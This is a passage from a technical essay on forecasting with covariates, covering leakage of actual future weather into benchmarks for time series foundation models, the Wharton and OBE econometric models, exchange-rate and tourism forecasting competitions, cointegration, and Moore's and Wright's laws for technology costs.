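The weather tasks are the clearest problem. Three of them use weather from Renewables.ninja, a service that reconstructs past weather. In the hourly version, the model forecasts a week of electricity demand and receives the reconstructed weather for all seven days, which makes the test ex post. Ansari and colleagues reasonably list weather forecasts among the covariates known in advance, but these three tasks use weather reconstructed afterwards.

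Retail also has an exception, the Walmart task, which treats ten covariates as known 39 weeks ahead. The original competition's data included local temperature, fuel prices, consumer prices and unemployment, none of which a store manager could know that far ahead.

The average gain on fev-bench is therefore partly an ex post result, though actual weather may not account for most of it. *t0* highlights a 51% reduction in loss for German electricity prices and the 43% reduction for Rossmann, both with covariates that a forecaster could have had. The largest deterioration it reports, 15%, was on an electricity series with weather covariates. The model did worse there despite having better weather information than any real user would have, so it must have used the covariates badly.

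Other tests of these models also supply actual weather. The guide to the forecasting software skforecast includes a comparison on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, which gives the models the actual temperature for the day they forecast. When *t0* repeated this comparison for late 2024, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 324 megawatts, compared with 433 for the best univariate model. This 25% advantage reflects both the use of actual temperature and other differences between the models.

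Benchmarks can also understate how much a covariate helps, because the models do not use all the information it provides. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by supplying the target's future values as a covariate, so a model only had to copy them. TabPFN-TS-3 nearly did so, with an error of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is the average error, on past data, of repeating the previous season's values. Chronos-2 had an error of 0.30, and 0.55 on holidays.

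Choi and colleagues found related weaknesses in five models, including Chronos-2 and t0. In one experiment, a spike in the covariate always led to a response in the target after a fixed delay. When the spike and the response coincided, Chronos-2 and another model, TimesFM-3, predicted a response that was too small. When the delay was long enough that the spike was already in the past, they predicted almost no response, although a simple regression on the same data still found much of the effect.

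Irrelevant covariates also made some models less accurate. Adding just one unrelated series increased TiRex-2's error, and adding larger numbers of them increased the error of Chronos-2 and t0. TimesFM-3 was almost unaffected. Extra information cannot worsen an optimal forecast, but these models evidently do not always produce one.

### Tests that replace actual values with forecasts

On three real tasks, Choi and colleagues also took each model's median forecast of the covariates and supplied it as if it were known. This increased the quantile loss compared with letting the model forecast all the series together, and the intervals contained the outcome less often.

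The result makes sense because the model's own covariate forecast adds no information to the history it came from. Supplying only the median also leaves out that forecast's uncertainty, as the standard regression interval does. When Choi and colleagues carried the uncertainty about the covariates through to the target, they recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

A covariate forecast can add new information if the forecaster has information that the model lacks. In the German price task, for example, prices depend heavily on the demand left after wind and solar power, and grid operators have weather forecasts and detailed knowledge of their networks. Their forecasts of demand and generation halved the loss on prices.

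To check how the model used the operators' forecasts, *t0* shifted them in time. A shift of 16 hours roughly doubled the loss. Even forecasts in random order were better than none, because they still indicated the general level of demand and generation.

The company Macrocosm ran a longer test on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. Each forecast used only information available at 9 a.m. the previous day, including 21 covariates on demand, renewable generation, power plant outages and weather.

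| Model | Accepts covariates | Mean absolute error, dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | yes | 13.78 |
| Chronos-2 | yes | 13.90 |
| t0-beta | yes | 14.46 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | no | 16.76 |
| Latest complete day's prices | no | 23.57 |

TimesFM-3's error was 18% lower than TimesFM-2.5's, but TimesFM-3 is also a newer model, so the covariates may not explain the whole difference. The test still shows that models with covariates can forecast well without information from the future. Their intervals were less reliable. Chronos-2's 80% intervals contained only 75% of the prices, although their coverage fell short by about as much in a separate test without covariates.

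A cleaner comparison is to run the same model with and without actual weather forecasts. *EnergyBench* (2026) does this for ten foundation models, which make live next-day forecasts for European power markets. Its covariate table, which includes forecast weather, is fixed before the outcomes are known. For models that cannot accept covariates, a regression first estimates the covariates' effect, and the model then forecasts the residuals.

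The live test also compares the models with the grid operators' forecasts, which are harder to beat than a repeat of yesterday's values. From 2 October to 2 November 2026, the operators forecast wind and solar generation better than Chronos-2 with covariates in every zone where both were available. Chronos-2 with covariates forecast demand better than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and the German–Luxembourg zone, but not in France. These results cover only one autumn month, and winter cold could change the results for demand.

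*Baguan-TS* (2026) also tests its model with numerical weather predictions, which forecasters have in practice, rather than observed weather. Its tests cover electricity demand in 18 Chinese cities and solar generation in 9. Archives of such predictions let a forecaster measure both how much a covariate improves the target forecast and how much of that improvement remains when the covariate must itself be forecast.

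## Whether the relationship lasts: economic models, exchange rates and tourism

Accurate weather forecasts improve a demand forecast only while demand keeps responding to the weather as it did before. In economics and tourism, models with covariates have often been less accurate than simple extrapolation, even when researchers gave them the covariates' actual future values. Better covariate forecasts could not have fixed those models, because the problem was in their equations.

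### Two models of the US economy

In the late 1960s, economists at the Wharton School and at the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the US Department of Commerce made quarterly forecasts with models of about fifty behavioural equations each. They supplied their own guesses for government spending, tax changes and other covariates that the models did not forecast. They also shifted the intercepts of individual equations, for example to allow for a dock strike that would hold up imports.

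A poor forecast could therefore result from the guesses, the adjustments or the equations. To separate these causes, Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, reconstructed the Wharton forecasts from the equations, preliminary data, guesses and adjustments used at the time. They then changed one of these and kept the rest the same.

Their worked example is the equation for spending on durable goods other than cars, in billions of 1958 dollars:

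$$C_t = 11.52 + 0.157\,Y_t - 0.0574\,K_{t-1}$$

Y is disposable income, which the model forecasts in other equations, and K is the stock of such goods that households already own. For the third quarter of 1966, the unadjusted model forecast spending $5.93 billion too low, even with the actual values of the outside covariates. With the correct income, the equation's forecast would still have been $4.03 billion too low. The remaining $1.9 billion of the error came from the rest of the model, which forecast income about $12.1 billion too low (0.157 × 12.1 = 1.9).

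The Wharton forecasters had added 2.00 to the intercept of this equation, which cut the equation's own error to $2.03 billion. With all their adjustments in place, the income forecast was slightly too high, which offset $0.08 billion of that error and left the equation's forecast only $1.95 billion too low.

*Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Haitovsky, Treyz and Su, 1974) compared the average absolute errors in forecasts of gross national product (GNP) over the year ahead. GNP was about $850 billion in 1968. The mechanical adjustments in the table correct each equation for its own recent errors, without any judgement.

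| Adjustment to the equations | Wharton, guessed covariates | Wharton, actual covariates | OBE, guessed covariates | OBE, actual covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own | 6.6 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Mechanical | 14.3 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| None | 27.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

All errors are in billions of dollars. The two models' records cover slightly different periods and use different mechanical rules, so the table is better for comparing versions of the same model than for ranking the two models.

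Replacing the guesses with actual values changed the average error by at most $4 billion, and increased it in four of the six comparisons. The adjustments had a much larger effect, cutting Wharton's error by as much as $21 billion. In their chapter on the OBE model, Haitovsky and colleagues concluded that wrong guesses about the covariates added no significant net error.

Haitovsky, Treyz and Su's *Introduction and Summary* (1974) describes a test of one fixed version of each model. The average error became a much larger part of the MSE once the forecasts went beyond the years used for estimation, which Haitovsky and colleagues attributed to structural shifts in some of the equations. At Wharton, the wage equations missed in the same direction quarter after quarter. A mechanical correction for recent errors can remove much of such a miss even when its cause is unknown.

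The models beat simple extrapolation for some variables but not others. In the same fixed-version test, with actual covariates, Haitovsky and colleagues found that the best OBE variant missed real GNP over the year ahead by 0.61%, while a forecast that repeated the latest quarterly change missed by 2.55%. For GNP in current dollars, repeating the latest change was more accurate at every horizon, and the OBE model missed by 2.53%. GNP in current dollars is real GNP multiplied by the price level, so the price forecasts must have caused most of that error.

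The forecasters' adjustments did not reverse this pattern. From 1967 to 1969, the adjusted OBE model with actual covariates had an average error of $11.2 billion for GNP in current dollars, compared with $3.5 billion for an autoregression on the last four quarters. For real GNP, the model was more accurate, with an average error of $5.8 billion against $9.3 billion. These averages rest on at most seven forecasts whose periods overlap, during years without a recession, so they are weak evidence about econometric models in general.

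### How errors offset one another

Oddly, using the actual values of covariates can make a forecast worse. One possible cause is the forecaster's judgement. In an invented example, a forecaster expects GNP of $850 billion but guesses government spending $5 billion too high. Each extra $1 billion of spending adds $2 billion to GNP in the model, so the model forecasts $860 billion. The forecaster finds this implausible and takes $10 billion off the intercept, which brings the forecast down to $850 billion. If GNP turns out to be $850 billion, this ex ante forecast was perfect. Replacing the guess with actual spending lowers the forecast to $840 billion, because the adjustment remains after the error it offset has been removed.

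In the formula from the first section, this makes the cross term negative. The ex ante forecast beats the ex post one when

$$2b \times \text{average of } (y - \hat{y}_{\text{post}})(x - \hat{x}) < -b^2\,\text{MSE}_x$$

Haitovsky and colleagues suspected that both groups of forecasters had adjusted their equations in this way, at least for the first quarter ahead, and that some had chosen their guesses partly by looking at the resulting forecasts. The second practice could explain why guessed covariates often did better in the OBE model even without adjustments. Neither explanation is proved, and with so few forecasts some of the differences may be due to chance.

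Part of Wharton's advantage with guessed covariates comes from substituted forecasts. The forecasters had twice assumed that an income tax surcharge would start earlier than it did, and for those quarters Haitovsky and colleagues used an alternative forecast without the surcharge. They also used a revised forecast that no longer assumed a strike at General Motors. These substitutions lowered the average year-ahead error by $1.2 billion. Without them, the 6.6 in the table would be about 7.8, still below 8.7.

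Offsetting errors also make it hard to repair a model one equation at a time. Wharton's forecasters usually improved the consumption equations they adjusted, but the forecast of total consumption improved less than one would expect, because the original errors had partly cancelled and the adjustments removed some of that cancellation. An accurate consumption forecast therefore did not prove that the consumption equation was good, since an error in forecast income could have offset the equation's own error.

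A later review of US and British macroeconomic forecasts, co-written by the economist Herman Stekler, found that the evidence clearly favoured judgemental adjustments. But someone who uses a model to answer what-if questions needs the equations themselves to be right. An adjustment made to cancel a bad guess about government spending will distort the answer when a planner enters a different path for spending. Haitovsky and colleagues found it hard to recommend that policymakers rely on conditional forecasts from such models at the time.

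### Exchange rates

The best-known failure of forecasts made with the covariates' actual future values concerns exchange rates. *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (1983), by the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff, tested three leading models of the dollar's exchange rate with the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a weighted average of currencies. The models used differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and similar variables. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated them as new data arrived and forecast one, six and twelve months ahead.

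None of the models was reliably more accurate than forecasting no change in the exchange rate. The no-change forecast uses only today's rate, while the models used future money supplies and interest rates that no trader could have known.

The models may have failed because their coefficients were estimated imprecisely from less than a decade of floating exchange rates. In a follow-up the same year, Meese and Rogoff replaced the estimates with a range of values that theory and earlier studies made plausible. Some models did better at horizons beyond a year, but all still failed at shorter horizons, so imprecise estimates do not fully explain the failure.

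Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered another explanation in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (2005). An exchange rate is the price of an asset, so it depends on what traders expect for many years ahead. Today's rate already reflects most of what they know, so under fairly general conditions it behaves almost like a random walk even if the economic theory is correct. This explains well why exchange rates are hard to forecast from currently known data, but less well why forecasts fail even when given the covariates' actual future values, unless expectations also moved for reasons that those covariates did not capture.

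The finding has weakened since 1983 but has not been overturned. Barbara Rossi's review *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) found that some covariates beat the no-change forecast, but that success depended on the currency, the horizon, the years and the form of the model. Engel and Steve Wu reported in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (2024) that a standard model fits the dollar's movements well in this century, though it fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. The relationship had changed, and they credit better monetary policy. Their covariates, such as interest rates and measures of global risk, are measured over the same period as the exchange rate, so a forecaster would still have to predict them.

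### The 2011 tourism competition

Tourism provides a broader test, with many series instead of a few currencies. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series supplied by tourism bodies and academics. The models with covariates included regressions with lagged variables, vector autoregressions, and regressions whose coefficients could change over time.

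The univariate methods were more accurate. For monthly and quarterly data, three fully automatic univariate methods forecast well, and two of them also gave intervals that contained the outcomes about as often as they should. For yearly data, a forecast that repeated the last value was hard to beat.

In the competition, the models with covariates were also more accurate ex ante, using forecasts of the covariates, than ex post, using their actual values. If poor covariate forecasts had been the main problem, the actual values should have improved the results. Forecasters' judgement is unlikely to explain the difference here, since the competition compared statistical methods.

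A change in the relationship can explain it. Let b be the estimated coefficient and β the current one, and suppose that the covariate's forecast is efficient, so that x = x̂ + u with the error u unrelated to x̂. Measuring everything from its mean, as before, we get

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{post}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{ante}} = b(b - 2\beta)\,\text{Var}(u)$$

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{ante}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{without}} = b(b - 2\beta)\,\text{Var}(\hat{x})$$

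Both differences are positive when the coefficient has fallen to less than half its estimated value or changed sign, the same condition as in the earlier case of a perfect covariate forecast. The ex post forecast is then the worst of the three and the forecast without the covariate is the best, which matches the ranking in the competition.

In the wheat example with irrigation, the estimated effect of a degree was −0.4 tonnes and the new effect −0.1. If half the variance of temperature is predictable, the results are:

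| Forecast of the yield | MSE |
|---|---|
| Without temperature | 0.12 |
| With forecast temperature | 0.20 |
| With actual temperature | 0.28 |

A temperature forecast that stays close to the average limits the error in the yield forecast, because the wrong coefficient then multiplies a smaller deviation. Improving the temperature forecast would make the yield forecast worse.

The competition's result doesn't prove that tourism coefficients had fallen by half. The equations may have been wrong from the start, or errors in the covariate forecasts may have happened to offset errors in the equations. The univariate methods also used the target's own past, which the simple algebra leaves out. But in each case the equation is the first thing to fix, and a tourist board that paid for better forecasts of foreign incomes would probably have wasted its money.

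### When a known covariate does not prevent bias

Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, showed that a forecast can fail because the target's dependence on its own past changes, even if the coefficient on the covariate stays the same. Their taxonomy splits the forecast error into 11 parts when the forecaster omits a relevant covariate, and into 19 when the forecaster includes it but has to forecast it. Most of the parts average out to zero and only make the forecasts noisier, but shifts in averages push the forecasts off in one direction.

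One equation from their simulation is enough to see this:

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The covariate z averages 5, so y averages 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Suppose the coefficient on the previous value of y rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and nothing else changes. If y starts at 10, its next value averages 0.75 × 10 + 5 = 12.5. A forecaster who knows z exactly but still uses the old equation forecasts 10 on average, which is 2.5 too low.

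The error grows if the forecaster keeps the old equation. The table shows the averages of one-period forecasts, each made after the previous outcome is known.

| Periods after the shift | Outcome | Forecast with z known | Error | Error of repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
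| Eventually | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Repeating the last value uses neither the covariate nor the equation, but from the second period onwards it is less biased than the old equation. It follows the target to its new level, while the old equation keeps moving the forecast back towards the previous level. Makridakis and colleagues likewise observe that simple methods in general tend to lose less accuracy when the process behind the data changes.

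Leaving z out of the equation does not prevent the bias. If z is unpredictable from its own past, an autoregression estimated before the shift has the same average errors as the equation with z known. In Hendry and Mizon's simulation, forecasts with and without the covariate failed in much the same way. The shift causes no bias if z averages zero, because y then averages zero whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.75.

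This result concerns only bias. Even when z's average is constant, knowing z lowers the MSE by removing the part of the error that comes from z's variation around that average. A power company can therefore forecast much better if it knows tomorrow's temperature, even though the climate has hardly changed since yesterday.

The covariate matters more for bias when its own average shifts. Return to the original equation with 0.5, and suppose that z's average rises from 5 to 9. The next value of y then averages 14. A forecaster who omits z forecasts 10 and is 4 too low. One who includes z makes an average error equal to 9 minus the average forecast of z:

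| Average forecast of z | Forecast of y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 (same as omitting z) | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 13 | 18 | −4 |
| 14 | 19 | −5 |

A forecast reduces the bias if it is closer to the new average than the old average is, which here means anywhere between 5 and 13. A forecast of 6 removes a quarter of the bias, even though it is still much closer to the old average than to the new one. Forecasts that move in the wrong direction, or more than twice as far as they should, increase the bias.

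When both kinds of shift happen together, the errors can offset each other here as well. Suppose that the 0.5 rises to 0.75 while z's average falls from 5 to 3. The next y averages 0.75 × 10 + 3 = 10.5. A forecaster who omits z, or who still expects it to be 5, forecasts 10 and is off by 0.5. A forecaster who knows that z will be 3 forecasts 8 and is off by 2.5. Knowing z makes the bias five times as large because it corrects only one of two errors that had nearly cancelled.

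### Tourism after the pandemic

COVID-19 caused one of the largest shifts in averages that tourism has seen. Travel abroad from mainland China almost stopped for three years and restarted in early 2023. That year, the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* and the International Institute of Forecasters held a competition to forecast the recovery. *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (Song, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that 24 teams took part, explanatory indicators improved accuracy, and combined forecasts generally beat single models. The Institute's 2023 call for participation presented the competition as the second round of one held during the pandemic, so it was not a rerun of the 2011 study, despite its name.

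All the forecasts were ex ante. Under the rules of the International Institute of Forecasters, teams received data on arrivals in 20 destinations up to February 2023 and had to submit monthly forecasts for August 2023 to July 2024 by 31 July 2023. They therefore also had to account for the several months between the end of the data and the start of the forecast period.

Li and Ruan (2026), in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, describe the method that won the contest for point forecasts. It had three steps:

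- They estimated arrivals for June 2023 from searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and from the number of direct flights.
- For July 2024, they extrapolated pre-pandemic arrivals with a combination of univariate models, then multiplied the result by a recovery coefficient between 0.6 and 1. The coefficient depended on their scores for each destination's travel policies, distance and recovery so far.
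- They joined the two points with an average of three curves and added the usual seasonal pattern.

The competition measured errors relative to those of a simple forecast on past data. Averaged over the 20 destinations, the results were:

| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| Li and Ruan | 2.15 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.42 |
| Last value repeated | 2.49 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.82 |
| Same month of the previous year repeated | 3.18 |

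The winner's error was 11% lower than the best univariate benchmark's. Li and Ruan beat all four benchmarks in 13 destinations, often by a wide margin. For Japan, their error was 0.84, compared with 4.61 for the best benchmark. But they lost heavily where travel stayed far below its old level. For Taiwan, which most mainland tourists still could not visit freely, their error was 7.85, compared with 0.35 for repeating the last value.

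These figures measure the value of the whole method, including the judgement in the recovery coefficients, so the 11% is not the gain from covariates. Comparing the two indicators shows more directly what covariates could do. In the 16 destinations with direct flights, search-based forecasts for the gap months had an average error of 1.67, compared with 2.79 for flight-based forecasts. The Maldives accounts for part of the difference, but without it the average error was still higher for flights (2.22) than for searches (1.68).

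Both indicators were already known, so neither error came from forecasting the covariate. The flight-based forecasts started from the latest recorded arrivals and increased them at the same rate as flights. Li and Ruan think that airlines restored flights faster than passengers returned, which made the forecasts for the Maldives, Thailand, Turkey and Australia too high. The relationship between search volumes and travel was steadier, perhaps because people look up visas and hotels shortly before they go.

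The two competitions probably disagree mainly because their univariate benchmarks were used in different conditions. In 2023, the latest arrivals reflected closed borders, and a method that extrapolated them could easily stay near the old level. Searches and policy changes contained information about the new level, and in Hendry and Mizon's example, moving the forecast even part of the way to the new level reduces the bias. In more ordinary years, a destination's past arrivals already reflect most of the effect of incomes and prices on tourism, so those covariates can add less.

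The covariates also differed in timing. Econometric models of tourism usually rely on incomes, exchange rates and relative prices over the forecast period, which the forecaster has to predict. Li and Ruan used search and flight data only up to June 2023, to establish where the recovery stood. If they had needed the search volume for July 2024, they would have had to forecast it too, and that might have been no easier than forecasting the arrivals.

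The second competition also provides much less evidence. The 2011 study covered 1,311 series, while the competition covered one country's travellers to 20 destinations in a single year, when the same reopening affected all of them. Covariates also did not improve every pandemic forecast. According to *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, a paper on another method for the same 20 destinations, Kourentzes and colleagues found in 2021 that univariate models with expert adjustments beat models with covariates in ex ante forecasts of arrivals. Experts who know that a border is about to open can adjust a forecast for it without modelling its effect in an equation.

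## Targets with a strong trend: theory and the costs of technologies

Search and flight data helped to forecast tourism in 2023 because past arrivals no longer predicted future arrivals well. Other series have changed at a fairly steady rate for decades. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by roughly a tenth a year since 1980. Extrapolation is hard to beat for a target with such a trend, which can even be easier to forecast than its causes.

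### A target smoother than its causes

Suppose a government subsidises solar panels from a budget that grows steadily. Its spending, y, is the capacity it buys, x, times the price per watt, z, so

$$\log y = \log x + \log z$$

Natural logarithms turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. An error of 0.26 in log y means the forecast is off by a factor of e^0.26, or about 1.3.

In this invented example, log x rises by an average of 0.30 a year and log z falls by 0.10, so log y rises by 0.20. Each is a random walk with drift, and the forecaster knows the drifts. The yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.30 for x and 0.25 for z, with a correlation of −0.9, because the same budget buys more panels in a year when they are unusually cheap. The yearly shock to y therefore has a variance of

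$$0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 2(-0.9)(0.30)(0.25) = 0.0175$$

Over four years the shocks add up to a variance of 0.07, so extrapolating spending gives a typical error of √0.07 = 0.26, compared with 0.60 for capacity and 0.50 for the price.

Now suppose the forecaster builds the spending forecast from its parts and takes the capacity from an outside projection with a typical error of 0.80. The variance of that error is 0.64. Shocks to x account for 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 of it, and independent noise in the projection accounts for the other 0.28. The shocks to x still largely cancel those to z, but the noise remains in the spending forecast.

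| Forecast of spending four years ahead | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate y | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Outside projection of x, extrapolate z | 0.07 + 0.28 = 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Actual future x, extrapolate z | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Extrapolate y, then add 0.25 × the surprise in x | 4 × 0.0119 = 0.0475 | 0.22 |

Surprisingly, the forecaster in the third row, who knows exactly how much capacity the government will buy, still does much worse than one who ignores capacity. Knowing x removes the errors caused by shocks to x, which had been cancelling the errors caused by shocks to z. If capacity jumps, the price has probably dropped, but this forecaster still extrapolates the price at its usual rate.

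To use x properly, the forecaster starts from the extrapolation of y and adds a coefficient c times the surprise in x, meaning the growth of log x beyond its usual drift. The shocks to x and y have a covariance of 0.09 − 0.0675 = 0.0225, so the yearly error variance is

$$0.0175 - 2c(0.0225) + c^2(0.09)$$

This has a minimum of 0.0119 at c = 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25. Any coefficient between 0 and 0.5 improves on extrapolation, but the accounting identity suggests a coefficient of 1. That would be right for working out how spending changes if capacity rises at a constant price, but the price does not stay constant in a forecast.

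The outside projection should have a coefficient of zero. Its error consists of x's own shocks plus noise, so the projection is the trend with noise added, and its departures from the trend contain no information about capacity.

Using the actual x at full strength beats extrapolating y unless the shocks strongly offset each other, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. If the shocks were independent, extrapolating y would have an error of 0.78, and knowing x would cut it to 0.50.

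### Splitting a trend into its parts

A forecaster without any outside information about x and z might still forecast each by its own average growth and add the results. This always gives the same answer as extrapolating y. Over a record of n years, the average growth rates satisfy

$$\frac{\log y_n - \log y_0}{n} = \frac{\log x_n - \log x_0}{n} + \frac{\log z_n - \log z_0}{n}$$

The two forecasts are identical, even if the estimated growth rates are far from the true drifts. Modelling the parts can therefore help only if it adds new information, such as a reason to expect capacity to grow faster or slower than its past growth suggests.

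However, the forecaster can easily overstate the uncertainty by treating the shocks to x and z as independent. This leaves out the correlation term and gives an error of √(4 × 0.1525) = 0.78, so a 95% interval would run from about a fifth of the forecast to 4.6 times it. The correct interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7 times the forecast.

The equivalence holds for products but not for sums. Suppose a wind farm costs 100, of which 60 is for turbines whose cost falls by 4% a year and 40 is for everything else, whose cost stays constant. The total falls by 2.4% in the first year, and extrapolating that rate for 25 years gives 55. Extrapolating the parts separately gives 22 + 40 = 62, and the total can never fall below 40.

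Real wind farms behave much like this. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that turbine costs had fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while other investment costs, such as installation and permits, had not fallen on average. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to be about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and level off at around $35. For solar power, both parts of the investment cost had fallen by about 12% a year, and a simpler model of the total performed similarly.

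The cost of renewable power also depends on interest rates, because most of the money is spent before the plant produces anything. Baumgärtner and Farmer think a conditional forecast is appropriate for someone asking how costs would change if bond yields changed. For their own unconditional forecast, they held yields at current levels, noting that they could make a lot of money if they could forecast yields better.

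### What a regression on trending levels measures

Forecasters often don't know the accounting identity behind a target and estimate a coefficient from past data. With trending series, the obvious regression gives the wrong one. Suppose log x grows by r a year and log y by g a year, each with only small fluctuations. The slope from regressing log y on log x is then

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\log x, \log y)}{\text{Var}(\log x)} \approx \frac{rg\,\text{Var}(t)}{r^2\,\text{Var}(t)} = \frac{g}{r}$$

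where t is the year. This is the ratio of the trends, and it would be the same if x had no effect on y at all.

In the subsidy example the ratio is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Over a twenty-year record, the trend accounts for about ten times as much of the variance of log x as the accumulated shocks do, so the regression would typically give a slope of around 0.63 with an excellent fit. Starting from the latest spending and multiplying the actual future growth of x by 0.67 would give a four-year error of 0.33, still worse than the 0.26 from extrapolation.

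Regressing the yearly growth of y on the yearly growth of x, with an intercept, avoids the problem. The intercept absorbs the average growth, so the slope depends only on whether y grew unusually fast in the years when x did. In the example, this regression gives a slope of 0.25 on average, with a standard error of about 0.08 from twenty yearly changes. Omitting the intercept restores part of the problem, because the slope then also reflects the average growth.

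### Series that stay together in the long run

Some trending series are linked by more than a similar growth rate. Two series are *cointegrated* if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them, such as their difference, keeps returning to a fixed average. Household income and consumption are a standard example from economic theory. Such a link might seem most useful for long-range forecasts, since it holds the series together in the long run.

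Christoffersen and Diebold (1998), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that at long horizons, univariate forecasts are as accurate by the usual measures as forecasts from a model of the whole system. The system model improves accuracy only at short and moderate horizons.

Their example uses one random walk and a second series that follows it with temporary noise:

$$x_t = \mu + x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

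If both shocks have a variance of 1, their formulas give the MSEs in the first two columns below. The last column adds the MSE for a forecaster who knows the future value of x.

| Horizon | From y's past alone | Knowing today's x | Knowing the future x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.62 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.62 | 11 | 1 |
| 50 | 51.62 | 51 | 1 |

Today's x shows how much of today's y is noise that will be gone by the next period. Knowing this lowers the MSE by 0.62 at every horizon. That is a 24% reduction at one period ahead but about 1% at fifty, because future shocks to x cause most of the error by then. Only knowing those shocks in advance would greatly improve a long-range forecast.

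Earlier simulations, starting with Robert Engle and Byung Sam Yoo's in 1987, seemed to show that accounting for cointegration greatly improves long-range forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold traced these gains to the benchmark, a model of the levels that did not require the series to behave like random walks. In short records, such a model tends to pull its forecasts back towards an average. They found that a model of the changes from one period to the next, which ignores cointegration, did just as well at long horizons as a model that uses it, and confirmed this in 4,000 simulated samples of 100 observations, with most coefficients estimated.

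The system model's only remaining advantage is that it forecasts the gap between y and x more accurately, with an MSE of 1 compared with 1.62 for the separate forecasts. The difference does not shrink at longer horizons. This matters to anyone who needs to forecast the gap itself, such as a bank that borrows at short-term interest rates and lends at long-term ones.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

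The costs of technologies provide a large real-world test. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more generally to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under *Wright's law*, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience.

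Write c for the log of the cost and X for the log of cumulative production. The two laws are

$$c_t = c_0 + \mu t \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_t = a + \omega X_t$$

with μ and ω both negative. Moore's law needs only the calendar, but Wright's law has a covariate. A forecaster who wants the cost in 2040 from Wright's law first has to forecast how much the industry will have produced by then.

If cumulative production grows exponentially, then X rises in a straight line, X_t = X_0 + rt. Putting this into Wright's law gives

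$$c_t = (a + \omega X_0) + \omega r\,t$$

which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. As long as r stays the same, the two laws fit the past equally well and give the same forecast.

Cumulative production follows an exponential path more closely than annual production does, so as a covariate it rarely adds information beyond its trend. If output grows by 10% a year for long enough, each year's output is only about a tenth of the total so far. Halving one year's output therefore lowers the cumulative total by about 5%. For the plastic polyvinyl chloride, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.024 for cumulative production.

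In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies. They used *hindcasts*, fitting each law to data up to some past year and forecasting the years after it. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew somewhat faster with the horizon, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but made large and erratic forecast errors. The two variables had moved together, so it was hard to separate their effects.

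### Hindcasts with and without production data

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on its own, modelling the log of the cost as a random walk with drift. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each forecast used only the technology's own costs in the six preceding years.

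For this method, with m yearly changes to estimate the drift and a yearly shock variance of K², the MSE at horizon h is

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. For a forecast 20 years ahead with m = 5, the second term is four times the first. In the subsidy example, having to estimate the drift from ten yearly changes would raise the error in extrapolated spending from 0.26 to 0.31.

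The errors grew with the horizon, as the formula predicts, but were larger than predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that an unusually large fall in cost tends to be followed by another. This assumption roughly doubles the expected squared error.

Their forecast for solar panels has held up well so far. At a fall of about 10% a year, the price would drop from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 price of $0.26, in 2020 dollars, which is slightly below the trend.

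The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, including the years to be forecast, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving.

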